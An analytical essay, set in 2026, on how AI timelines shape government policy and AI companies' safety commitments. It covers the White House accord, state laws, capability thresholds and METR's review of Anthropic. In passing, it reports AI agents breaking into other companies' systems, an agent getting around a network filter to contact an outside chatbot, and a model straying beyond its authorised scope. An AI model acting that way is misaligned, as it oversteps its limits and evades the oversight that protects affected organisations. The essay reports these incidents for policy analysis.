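On 29 September 2026, the heads or senior executives of Google, xAI, Anthropic, Meta, Nvidia and OpenAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026) describes the accord as a single page of voluntary commitments. The companies promised to monitor models during training and use, have an internal team check those controls, and accept outside evaluation. Nothing in the accord appears to be legally binding. The same day, Trump ordered federal agencies to say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence" where the law allows.

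Recent incidents best explain the timing. OpenAI and Anthropic had reported that their AI agents had hacked into other companies' systems, and the signatories promised to stop their tools from gaining access to systems "in unintended ways", according to Hindustan Times' *After White House accord, Trump announces formation of Super Intelligence Force*. Amodei had also called for companies to slow the development of new models, with support from Altman and Elon Musk. Forecasts may have influenced those executives, but they don't seem to have persuaded Trump, who repeatedly called warnings about AI a "hoax".

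Company lobbying doesn't fully explain why the accord was so weak. El Cronista's *What is Trump's 'Super Intelligence Force'?* reports that some industry leaders had recently asked for federal regulation and that Trump ruled it out. Notebookcheck's *OpenAI and Anthropic staff ask Washington to slow AI down* reports that in July more than 1,290 employees of leading AI companies, including Amodei, signed a letter asking the government to help build tools that could verifiably slow AI development if necessary. Such tools would let governments slow development later without committing them to do it now. The accord's published terms don't include them. Its voluntary form better matches the approach Vance praised at its launch, which was to work with AI companies instead of regulating them, according to *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026).

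The accord gave no new money to CAISI or any other safety body. On 4 October Trump announced a Super Intelligence Force of senior officials, who have 120 days, until about the start of February 2027, to report on the risks and opportunities of AI.

### California and New York

State legislators went further than the White House and started before the incidents of 2026. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed SB 53 in September 2025, and it took effect in January 2026. The law requires the largest developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks and to report serious safety incidents. New York's governor signed a similar law, the RAISE Act, in December 2025, to take effect in January 2027.

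Both laws apply to companies based on the computing power behind their models, and California's adds duties for companies with large revenues. Neither law depends on a date for AGI. Newsom had vetoed a stricter bill in 2024 and asked a group of academics for advice. Their argument was based on what AI might do rather than when it will be able to do it. They said legislators need not wait for a disaster, just as nobody has to see a nuclear weapon explode to know that it would do great harm.

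Lobbying probably affected how strict the laws were. Technology companies fought the bill that Newsom vetoed, and Anthropic endorsed its milder successor. New York's legislature approved fines of up to $30 million for repeated violations, but the final agreement reduced the maximum to $3 million after industry objections. The federal government has also tried to stop such laws. Platformer cites a report that Trump officials pressed Republican legislators in Nebraska and Tennessee to weaken or abandon bills on AI safety and transparency.

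### What to do when experts disagree

Legislators in both states faced what the International AI Safety Report calls the "evidence dilemma", in which acting early and waiting for proof both carry risks. The report's first edition, published in January 2025, describes two ways to ease it. A government can decide in advance which protections to apply if a model shows a particular dangerous ability, or it can require the developer to provide evidence of safety before releasing the model. In the second case, the developer pays to resolve some of the uncertainty.

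In a RAND report, Sarma and colleagues separate measures worth having on any timeline, such as government testing capacity, from those that suit only a short or a long one. Waiting to see what happens to jobs, for example, makes sense only if AGI is far away, because governments need years to create retraining programmes and flexible benefits, and mass unemployment could arrive sooner. Language models drafted most of the report's text, which staff checked and revised.

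The division is useful, but it partly reflects cost. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a dangerous system would do harm of 2,000 if it arrived with no protection. A testing body costs 1 a year and would reduce the harm by 10%, or 200. A licensing rule costs the economy 100 a year and would reduce it by 80%, or 1,600. The testing body is worth paying for when the chance that the system arrives in a given year is above 0.5%, and the licensing rule when that chance is above 6.25%.

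| | Cost per year | Harm prevented if the system arrives | Worth it if p is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testing body | 1 | 200 | 0.5% |
| Licensing rule | 100 | 1,600 | 6.25% |

Between years 4 and 10, p averages 0.3% on Expert A's timeline and 2% on Expert B's. B's timeline would justify the testing body but not the licensing rule. Kokotajlo's odds for the current presidential term come to roughly 10% a year, which would justify either measure. A's timeline would not justify even the cheap testing body, unless the body also provided at least 0.4 in benefits each year by finding faults in today's models. Measures that are justified on every timeline are therefore usually cheap or already useful. The case for these measures still depends somewhat on the date, because many would not be ready in time if AGI came very soon.

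Sarma and colleagues give somewhat inconsistent advice about how cautious a government should be. They advise it to plan for security using the shorter of the plausible timelines, because being unprepared is worse than building a testing body too soon. But they also warn that this kind of reasoning can justify almost any precaution if taken far enough. The two points can both be right if officials apply the first to cheap preparations and demand better evidence for expensive rules.

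### Narayanan and Kapoor against speculative probabilities

In a 2024 essay, *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that forecasters have no good way to estimate the chance that AI will cause human extinction, because there are no comparable past events to count and no accepted theory from which to calculate it. They consider such estimates personal judgements expressed as numbers, and argue that governments should not restrict people's freedom on that basis.

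Narayanan and Kapoor recommend resilience, which means making society better able to resist and recover from harm whatever its source. To prepare for attacks using a model like Mythos, a government could help hospitals and power companies repair software faster, which would be useful whether the attacker had the latest model, an older one or no AI. Narayanan and Kapoor are wary of restricting powerful AI to a few companies, because one failure or theft could then do enormous damage. Resilience is less useful against harms from which society could not recover, but they think such harms are much less likely than their critics do.

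Ajeya Cotra, who in 2020 published an influential model of when transformative AI might arrive, worries more about catastrophe but shares some of their caution. Cotra (2026), in *Science and speculation*, compares science to a court that excludes rumours even when they are true. Such standards are slow, but they help people with different beliefs and interests agree. She thinks loosening them would be more likely to produce bans on vaccines than carefully designed AI rules.

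Cotra's disagreement is about time. Svante Arrhenius estimated in 1896 how much carbon dioxide emissions would warm the planet, and scientists took about 80 years to reach a consensus. AI is changing much faster than that, and by the time researchers have measured one generation of tools, people may be using the next. Cotra cites a randomised trial by METR, which found that AI tools from early 2025 slowed experienced programmers down. When METR tried to study tools from late 2025, the experiment broke down because programmers left or changed their tasks to avoid working without AI.

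Cotra still thinks scientists have a chance of agreeing in time to support serious technical standards, though she gives no probability. She reasons that faster progress also gives them more to study, and researchers already have thousands of public examples of AI agents lying, cheating or getting around safeguards. Her argument also shows why it is hard to keep timelines out of policy. Waiting for scientific consensus makes sense only if there is enough time to reach it, which is itself a judgement about the timeline. Narayanan and Kapoor make that judgement, since they expect AI to spread through the economy over decades.

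### The cost of acting too early

Sarma and colleagues list several ways a premature rule can do harm. A large company can afford lawyers and paperwork that would ruin a new competitor. Limits on publishing models may concentrate power in a few laboratories, and broad restrictions may prevent people from using AI to defend against attacks. Researchers may also abandon useful projects, which nobody can count. These losses are easy to overlook beside a vivid catastrophe, but rejecting every rule because of them is as much a mistake as accepting every rule because the possible harm is unlimited.

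Rules on AI can go out of date quickly. When the European Commission proposed the AI Act in 2021, the draft had no specific provisions for general-purpose models, and legislators had to add them after such models became widely used. Companies then faced duties before the technical standards explaining how to comply were ready. Quinn reports in *Tech Leaders Call to 'Stop the Clock' on EU AI Act* that 49 business leaders asked for a two-year pause in 2025. They had a financial interest in delay, but the missing standards were a real problem. EU lawmakers later postponed the duties for high-risk systems.

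Correcting a mistake in the AI Act requires new legislation, while Trump could cancel Biden's order in a day. An executive order is therefore an easier way to try out an uncertain rule, but it offers little security to a safety programme that needs ten years to work. California's legislators chose a compromise between the two, a permanent law that requires a state agency to recommend changes every year as the technology develops. This lets legislators revise the rules without first agreeing on when AGI will arrive.

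## How AI firms have used timelines

The companies that build advanced AI make their own forecasts and set their own budgets, so fewer people have to accept an estimate before it has an effect. OpenAI once gave its safety researchers a deadline. Google DeepMind has favoured protections it could deploy at short notice. Anthropic has promised protections that depend on what its models can do, regardless of the date.

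### OpenAI's four-year goal

In July 2023 OpenAI set up a "superalignment" team under its chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, and the researcher Jan Leike. Alignment means getting an AI system to pursue the aims its developers intend. OpenAI thought superintelligence could arrive before the end of the decade and gave the team four years to solve the main technical problems of controlling it. It also promised the team 20% of the computing capacity it had already secured. The researchers planned to build an AI system about as good at alignment research as a person and then have it do much of the work.

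Few companies have tied a safety budget to a timeline as openly as OpenAI. A programme that finished in July 2027 would be ready more than two years before the end of 2029. It would be too late if superintelligence arrived before then, but OpenAI didn't say how likely it thought that was.

OpenAI's promise was smaller than it sounded, because it covered a fifth of the computing capacity the company had in July 2023, not of what it bought later. If capacity had then doubled every year, that fifth would have made up 10% of the total after one year and just over 1% after four. OpenAI also didn't explain whether the team could use the full fifth all the time or had to spread a smaller amount over the four years.

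The team produced research, including an experiment in which a weak model supervised a much stronger one and brought out part of the stronger model's ability. But in May 2024, ten months after the announcement, Sutskever and Leike resigned and OpenAI disbanded the team. Leike wrote that the team had sometimes struggled to get computing capacity. Fortune reported, citing people who knew the team's work, that management had repeatedly turned down the team's requests for more and that the team never came close to using 20%.

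That summer a group of US senators asked whether OpenAI would keep the promise. The company replied that the promise had always covered safety work across the company over several years. That interpretation would let OpenAI count work that other teams were already doing, and it doesn't appear to have published figures that would let anyone check.

OpenAI went on expecting rapid progress, so a longer timeline doesn't explain what happened to the superalignment team. The company now hopes to build an AI researcher by March 2028 that can advance both "deep learning and alignment", according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* That date is only eight months after the superalignment deadline. OpenAI's leaders seem to have dropped the budget they had attached to an early date, even though they still believe in one.

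### Protections that are ready early

*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) sets out Google DeepMind's strategy. Shah, Irpan and colleagues are highly uncertain about when powerful AI will arrive but find it plausible that developers will build it by 2030. They conclude that a developer needs an "anytime" approach, meaning protections that it could put in place quickly if needed. Such protections resemble the programme with a two-year lead time in the earlier example, whose official could safely wait for news.

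This affects which research the company chooses. Some approaches might give general theoretical guarantees of safety but may not be ready in time. Others are rougher and rely on experiments, but developers could use them sooner. Shah and colleagues mostly choose protections that fit the way developers already build models. Without needing a new kind of AI, a company can train a model to refuse dangerous requests, use another AI system to watch for harmful behaviour, or let only vetted users access a dangerous ability.

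Suppose a quick method takes one year to develop and would remove 30% of the risk, while a theoretical method takes ten years and would remove 80% (these numbers are invented). Neither method helps if AGI arrives before the method is ready. The expected reduction in risk is therefore 30% × (1 − F(1)) for the quick method and 80% × (1 − F(10)) for the theoretical one, where F(t) is the chance that AGI arrives within t years.

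| Timeline | Chance of arrival within ten years | Quick method | Theoretical method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert B | 15% | about 30% | 68% |
| Daniel Kokotajlo, March 2026 | about 73% | 27% | 22% |

With these numbers, the quick method does better only if the chance of arrival within ten years is above roughly 63%. A developer could find 2030 plausible and still put the chance far below 63%, so a plausible early date is not enough reason to neglect theory. But quick methods also protect people from today's models, and developers can find out now whether they work, whereas a theory might still be unfinished after ten years. A large company can also pay for both.

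Shah and colleagues assume that AI abilities will grow fairly smoothly as developers add computing capacity and research effort. If so, a developer can test its protections on each new generation of models and prepare only for the next few. They allow that this growth could be fast. If AI systems start to speed up AI research, several generations might pass in a few months, leaving people little time to react. Shah and colleagues therefore expect that AI may have to take on more of the safety work too. They leave new risks from superintelligence for later research, which is a gamble if progress does become that fast.

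### Abilities instead of dates

A *capability threshold* is a stated ability of an AI system that is meant to trigger a safety measure whenever someone observes it. OpenAI's 2025 safety framework, for example, rated a model "high" for self-improvement if it helped each of the company's researchers as much as a capable mid-career engineer would, and it required stronger security for a model with that rating. A company that uses thresholds doesn't have to settle whether AGI is five or fifty years away, and it doesn't pay for the most expensive protections until a model reaches the threshold that requires them.

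A company that ties its safeguards to capability thresholds still needs forecasts. Suppose a safeguard takes a year to build, and models pose a real danger six months after crossing the threshold. A company that starts work when a model crosses the threshold will finish six months late. To avoid this, it must either set the threshold at a weaker ability or start before any model reaches it. Shah and colleagues suggest that developers schedule their work on protections using forecasts of when a model will reach the threshold. These forecasts are at least easier to make than forecasts of when AGI will arrive.

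In its 2023 Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic set thresholds for its models and pledged to pause development if a model crossed one before the matching safeguards were ready. It loosened the pledge in February 2026. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors.

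A reasonable argument for the change is that a company that pauses alone may give the lead to a less careful one. But a company is most tempted to skip a safeguard when its rivals are close, and Anthropic judges for itself how large its lead is. The new condition also makes the pledge depend on a date again, because judging the size of a lead means estimating how soon a rival will catch up.

The revised policy depends heavily on risk reports that Anthropic publishes about itself. METR (2026) reviewed the part of the February report on automated research and concluded that the evidence did not adequately support the company's case. Part of that evidence was a survey of how staff used Anthropic's models, and METR criticised its sample size and the content and framing of its questions. METR also thought the company had overlooked the possibility that AI would greatly speed up research before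 fully automating it.

Anthropic's second report, published in August, still rated the risk from automated research as "low", but with less confidence because its models had become too capable for its best tests to measure, according to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blog post summarising the 186-page report. Once a model gets nearly everything right on a test, the test can no longer show whether the model has crossed the threshold. Safeguards may also fail after a threshold is crossed. Anthropic disclosed that it had failed to notice an eleven-month gap in one of its automated filters against chemical and biological misuse.

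### METR's assessment of Anthropic

From 12 August to 29 October 2026, METR examined Anthropic's internal work in much more depth. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that the company gave METR data on training, computing capacity and the results of unreleased models, and let it interview staff. METR published its conclusions on 5 November.

METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR called this estimate very uncertain and thought the true figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times. On Anthropic's own index of benchmark scores, progress since October 2025 had been 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the change. It guessed, again with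 great uncertainty, that about 80% of the speed-up came from using AI in the research.

If progress speeds up, a plan that depends on thresholds can fail. Suppose Anthropic had set a threshold that it expected to reach 18 months before real danger, based on the old pace of progress. The warning would shrink to about 14 months if progress were 1.3 times as fast, nine months if twice as fast and six months if three times as fast. A safeguard that takes a year to build would be ready in time only in the first case.

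METR cautioned that the index may exaggerate how much more useful the models have become, because it covers tasks that are easy to check. It added that progress between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make the recent pace look more exceptional than it is. But the pace could rise further if AI takes over more research tasks. METR saw no convincing evidence of a major obstacle in the next 12 months, but it had little confidence in that conclusion, and its view of the possible obstacles changed several times during the work. NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* mentions some disagreement within METR's team.

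In informal polls, Anthropic employees who used the most capable internal model gave a far higher figure, estimating that it made them about 12 times as productive. METR treated these answers as very weak evidence. People had answered quickly, and even if each of them did work much faster, the company as a whole would speed up by less, because some steps would still take as long as before.

Outsiders can't check most of this. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) describes how METR gave Anthropic a full report of about 100 pages, and the company removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder responsible for the scaling policy, defended the redactions, arguing that the details were commercially sensitive and could show other companies how to go faster. METR acknowledged that the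 public has to rely on its judgement more than it would like. METR is funded by donations and takes no payment for its evaluations, although AI companies give it access and free use of their models.

METR also compared its findings with Anthropic's August risk report. According to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026), Anthropic wrote in the report that AI made its research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast. METR read the public report and a private version, and judged that the public one "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring".

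Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, wrote that, on her reading of the assessment and Anthropic's policy, the company seemed to have already crossed its threshold for "dramatic acceleration" of research. The threshold is meant as an early warning before AI can do the research alone. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz quotes her remark in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*.

Anthropic's August statement that AI had not yet doubled the pace of its research is plausible, but the published figures don't prove it. If the pace rose from 1 to 2 and AI accounts for 80% of the increase, the pace without AI would be 1.2, so AI would be making research about 1.7 times as fast. The same calculation gives about 1.2 times at the bottom of METR's range and 2.1 times at the top, so the statement could be false within METR's uncertainty.

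McCandlish promised that Anthropic would publish its own analysis of its speed in the coming weeks, including where it stood against the policy and what new safety steps it would take. Anthropic does not appear to have published this analysis by late November. It had already estimated an acceleration of at least 1.5 times for Claude Opus 5.5 in September and 1.7 times for Haiku 5.5. METR's figure was higher because it included models that Anthropic had not released. An official who can study only released models will therefore notice an acceleration late, perhaps after the company has crossed its own threshold.

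### What moved companies in 2026

OpenAI and Anthropic stopped some of their work in the summer and autumn of 2026. OpenAI gave dates for several of its decisions in a September post, *Path to Astra*, and Anthropic described its decisions in *Improving our alignment and security efforts*. The Associated Press, the Press Trust of India and Reuters reported the later decisions. In the table, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Astra are OpenAI models, and Hugging Face is a company that hosts AI models and data.

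| Date in 2026 | Decision | What had happened |
|---|---|---|
| 7 August | OpenAI pauses internal work on GPT-6 Astra that doesn't meet tighter controls | It could not rule out that the model had reached its "critical" level for cyberattacks |
| 18 August | OpenAI announces a two-week pause in some of its training | Its agents had broken into Hugging Face in July |
| 31 August | Anthropic says it halted outside cyber tests and paused riskier training for several weeks | Its models had broken into three organisations during tests |
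| 12 September | Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, calls for slower development | Concern about runaway AI was growing |
| By 25 September | OpenAI pauses other training, testing and tool use for its most capable models | An agent had got around a network filter and contacted an outside chatbot |
| 28 September, as reported | OpenAI shelves the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra | The model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in tests |

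Incidents explain most of these decisions better than forecasts do. News reports disagree about which incident led to OpenAI's September pause. The Associated Press linked it to agents that had probed US government websites during the summer. In either case, OpenAI was reacting to something its agents had already done. None of the training pauses seems to have followed a change in anyone's estimate of when AGI would arrive.

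The decision of 7 August is the best example of a threshold changing what a company did. OpenAI later classified Astra as "critical" and restricted access to its full cyber abilities. But it had known since 20 July that its agents had probably attacked Hugging Face, so it might have tightened its controls even without a threshold.

A threshold can also lead to safeguards without stopping a model's development or release. According to *2027*, a personal blog post by therandomarchivist, OpenAI published safety documents on 17 November for a newer model, Astra 6.2, which it rated "high" for self-improvement. It still released the model. OpenAI's 2025 framework required safeguards for a "high" rating, and only a "critical" rating could halt development.

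Amodei's essay is the closest example of a decision based on a forecast. He wanted AI companies to "slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models" so that safety measures could catch up. He also argued that advances now came mainly from AI's growing ability to build the next generation of AI, which is a claim about the present as much as a forecast. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI backed his call for a slowdown, while President Trump and Nvidia's Jensen Huang opposed it.

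Amodei's essay called for a slowdown but did not commit anyone to one. It proposed that independent evaluators work inside AI companies, that the companies coordinate their pace and that governments cooperate. Anthropic committed to act alone only on the first proposal. The Indian Express reports that Anthropic finished training one unreleased model in August or September and another in September or October, so its work on new models continued around the time of the essay. Anthropic was also preparing to sell shares to the public, and evidence of rapid progress could have helped the sale.

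The pauses were short, too. At the pace METR estimated, a company makes two years of progress in one. If it stopped everything for two weeks, it would still make about 1.9 years of progress that year. A pause of that length may be enough to repair a faulty filter, but it adds very little time for building protections that take longer to develop.

Companies responded to METR's assessment mainly by promising to measure and report. According to Mowshowitz's *AI #196*, OpenAI published data on how well its models predict text after their initial training, in addition to the analysis McCandlish promised, and suggested that companies use such data to judge the pace of development. Companies would need a measure like this to agree on a slower pace and check that everyone kept to it.

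### Safety budgets nobody publishes

No leading AI company appears to publish its safety spending, and the White House accord of September 2026 set no spending level. Outsiders can see pauses, published research and job changes, but can't tell whether a company spent more on safety after its leaders came to expect AGI sooner.

A single percentage could also mislead. Suppose a company's total budget triples from 100 to 300 while the share for safety falls from 10% to 5%. Safety spending rises by half, from 10 to 15, which the company could truthfully announce as a large increase, but all other spending more than triples, from 90 to 285. To judge whether protection is keeping up, an outsider would need both amounts and a definition of safety work strict enough to exclude improvements the company would have made anyway.

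How companies divide their computing capacity would be just as informative. Nikola Jurkovic, who writes about how people should prepare for short timelines, considers independent assessments of this to be some of the most useful technical work that outsiders could do. METR's work inside Anthropic shows that a company can let evaluators see sensitive data, though the redactions show that it may not let them publish what they find.

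### Why a short timeline can speed up both

Persuading an AI company that AGI is near may lead it to spend more on safety, on building AGI, or on both. Sarma and colleagues list this among the limits of current forecasting methods, because forecasts affect what they predict. Sarma and colleagues also treat investment as evidence of what is coming, since investors risk their own money, and some models they describe use hardware spending to project dates. But investors read forecasts too. If a forecast of an early date attracts money for more computers, a model that counts those computers will project an even earlier date. Investors and forecasters may therefore agree partly because they influence each other.

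Competition adds to the effect. One year's work is about a tenth of a company's total effort in a ten-year race but half in a two-year race, so each decision about this year's budget matters about five times as much in the shorter race. This applies to research on both safety and more capable models. But since other people would bear most of the harm from an accident, managers have a stronger financial reason to respond to a shorter timeline by building faster than by investing more in safety.

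Sometimes the same project serves both safety and capabilities. OpenAI's superalignment team wanted an AI system that could do alignment research, and such a system could probably do a good deal of other AI research too. How much of each it did would depend on how the company divided its computing power. A company could sincerely describe the system as a safety investment while using it mostly to build a more capable successor.

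Publishing evidence about the pace can also have mixed effects. Officials need to know how fast AI research is speeding up, and Sarma and colleagues consider this the leading indicator most relevant to sudden gains in ability. But they expect companies to hesitate to share it because they worry about competitors, regulators and their reputations. McCandlish's reason for the redactions is more troubling, because evidence that would persuade officials to act early could also help rivals move faster. Anthropic benefits from secrecy, so this argument deserves some suspicion, but it isn't obviously wrong. Companies could give the details to a government testing body without publishing them.

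Jurkovic's estimates could also delay the technology's arrival by alarming companies into pausing development. He assumes that nobody deliberately slows it, so a later arrival after a two-year pause, for example, wouldn't prove him wrong.

### When slow measures become too slow

Jurkovic has changed his timeline twice in 2026. His earlier post, *Orienting to 3 year AGI timelines*, assumed a median date of 2027 for AGI as he defines it. In February 2026 he moved the median to the end of 2029 because his predictions for 2025 had been too optimistic about progress. On 17 November he added another note to the post, changing the median to around the end of 2027, mainly because of METR's assessment.

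A three-year safety programme that began in February 2026 would have been due to finish about ten months before his median date. By November, he had moved that date earlier, and the same programme was due to finish about 14 months after it.

In *Orienting to 1 year AGI timelines*, Jurkovic (2026) thinks the median date for superintelligence may be early 2028 if nobody intervenes, and that AI will probably speed up AI research dramatically in 2027. He expects that unless the leading company solves alignment during that period, avoiding catastrophe will often require a pause or a much slower pace, beginning within 6 to 12 months. He also thinks most people working on AI safety outside technical research are following plans that won't produce results by then.

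He would have them do one of a few things that could work quickly. They could press AI companies to slow down without waiting for governments, or lobby California for a law or executive order. He would lobby the federal government only after an incident about ten times as severe as the one at Hugging Face. Technical researchers could gather the measurements and evidence of risk needed for a pause. He still wants some people to work on alignment and on controlling the first automated researchers, in case there is no pause.

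As with Mosca's inequality for encryption, a safety measure offers no protection if it isn't ready in time. But a median date of early 2028 for superintelligence leaves some chance that it comes much later, and a slow measure would still be useful in that case.

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a three-year programme has a 25% chance of being ready in time and would then remove 30% of the risk. Its expected reduction in risk is 7.5%. If a pause would remove all of the risk and a campaign for one had a 5% chance of success, the campaign's expected reduction would be 5%. With a 20% chance of success, it would be 20%, well above the programme's. So somebody who accepts Jurkovic's timeline can still disagree with his advice if they think a pause within a year is very unlikely.

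A pause would also give slow measures time to finish, which would make them useful again. Paul Christiano, a former head of safety at the US government's AI testing body, makes a related argument in his 2026 lectures (*One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*). He argues that companies should probably slow down now, until they have the security, governance and risk management to stop later when it matters most. Christiano sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation but was speaking for himself.

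The evidence for such short timelines is recent and disputed. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam compares influential forecasts with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI in their own work, and finds that AI handles much shorter tasks there than the forecasts suggest. Between June and October, the length of tasks that OpenAI's systems could complete 80% of the time also grew far more slowly than forecasters would have predicted.

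METR measured progress on well-specified tasks, while Naam is concerned with messier real ones, so both could be right. Naam had little detailed data from Anthropic, where METR found the acceleration. Jurkovic's conclusion depends on whether rapid gains on easily checked tasks will soon spread to the most important research. METR found that AI could not yet, on its own, make the most important contributions to training a model, although Anthropic's researchers told METR they had seen signs that this was starting to change.

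Mowshowitz thinks very rapid progress in 2027 is a real possibility but warns against assuming it. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, he rejects both plans that need more time than that and plans with no fallback if AGI takes longer. A safety group that follows his advice could move most of its staff to work that produces results within a year and keep a few on slower programmes, which would be hard to restart if AGI turned out to be ten years away.
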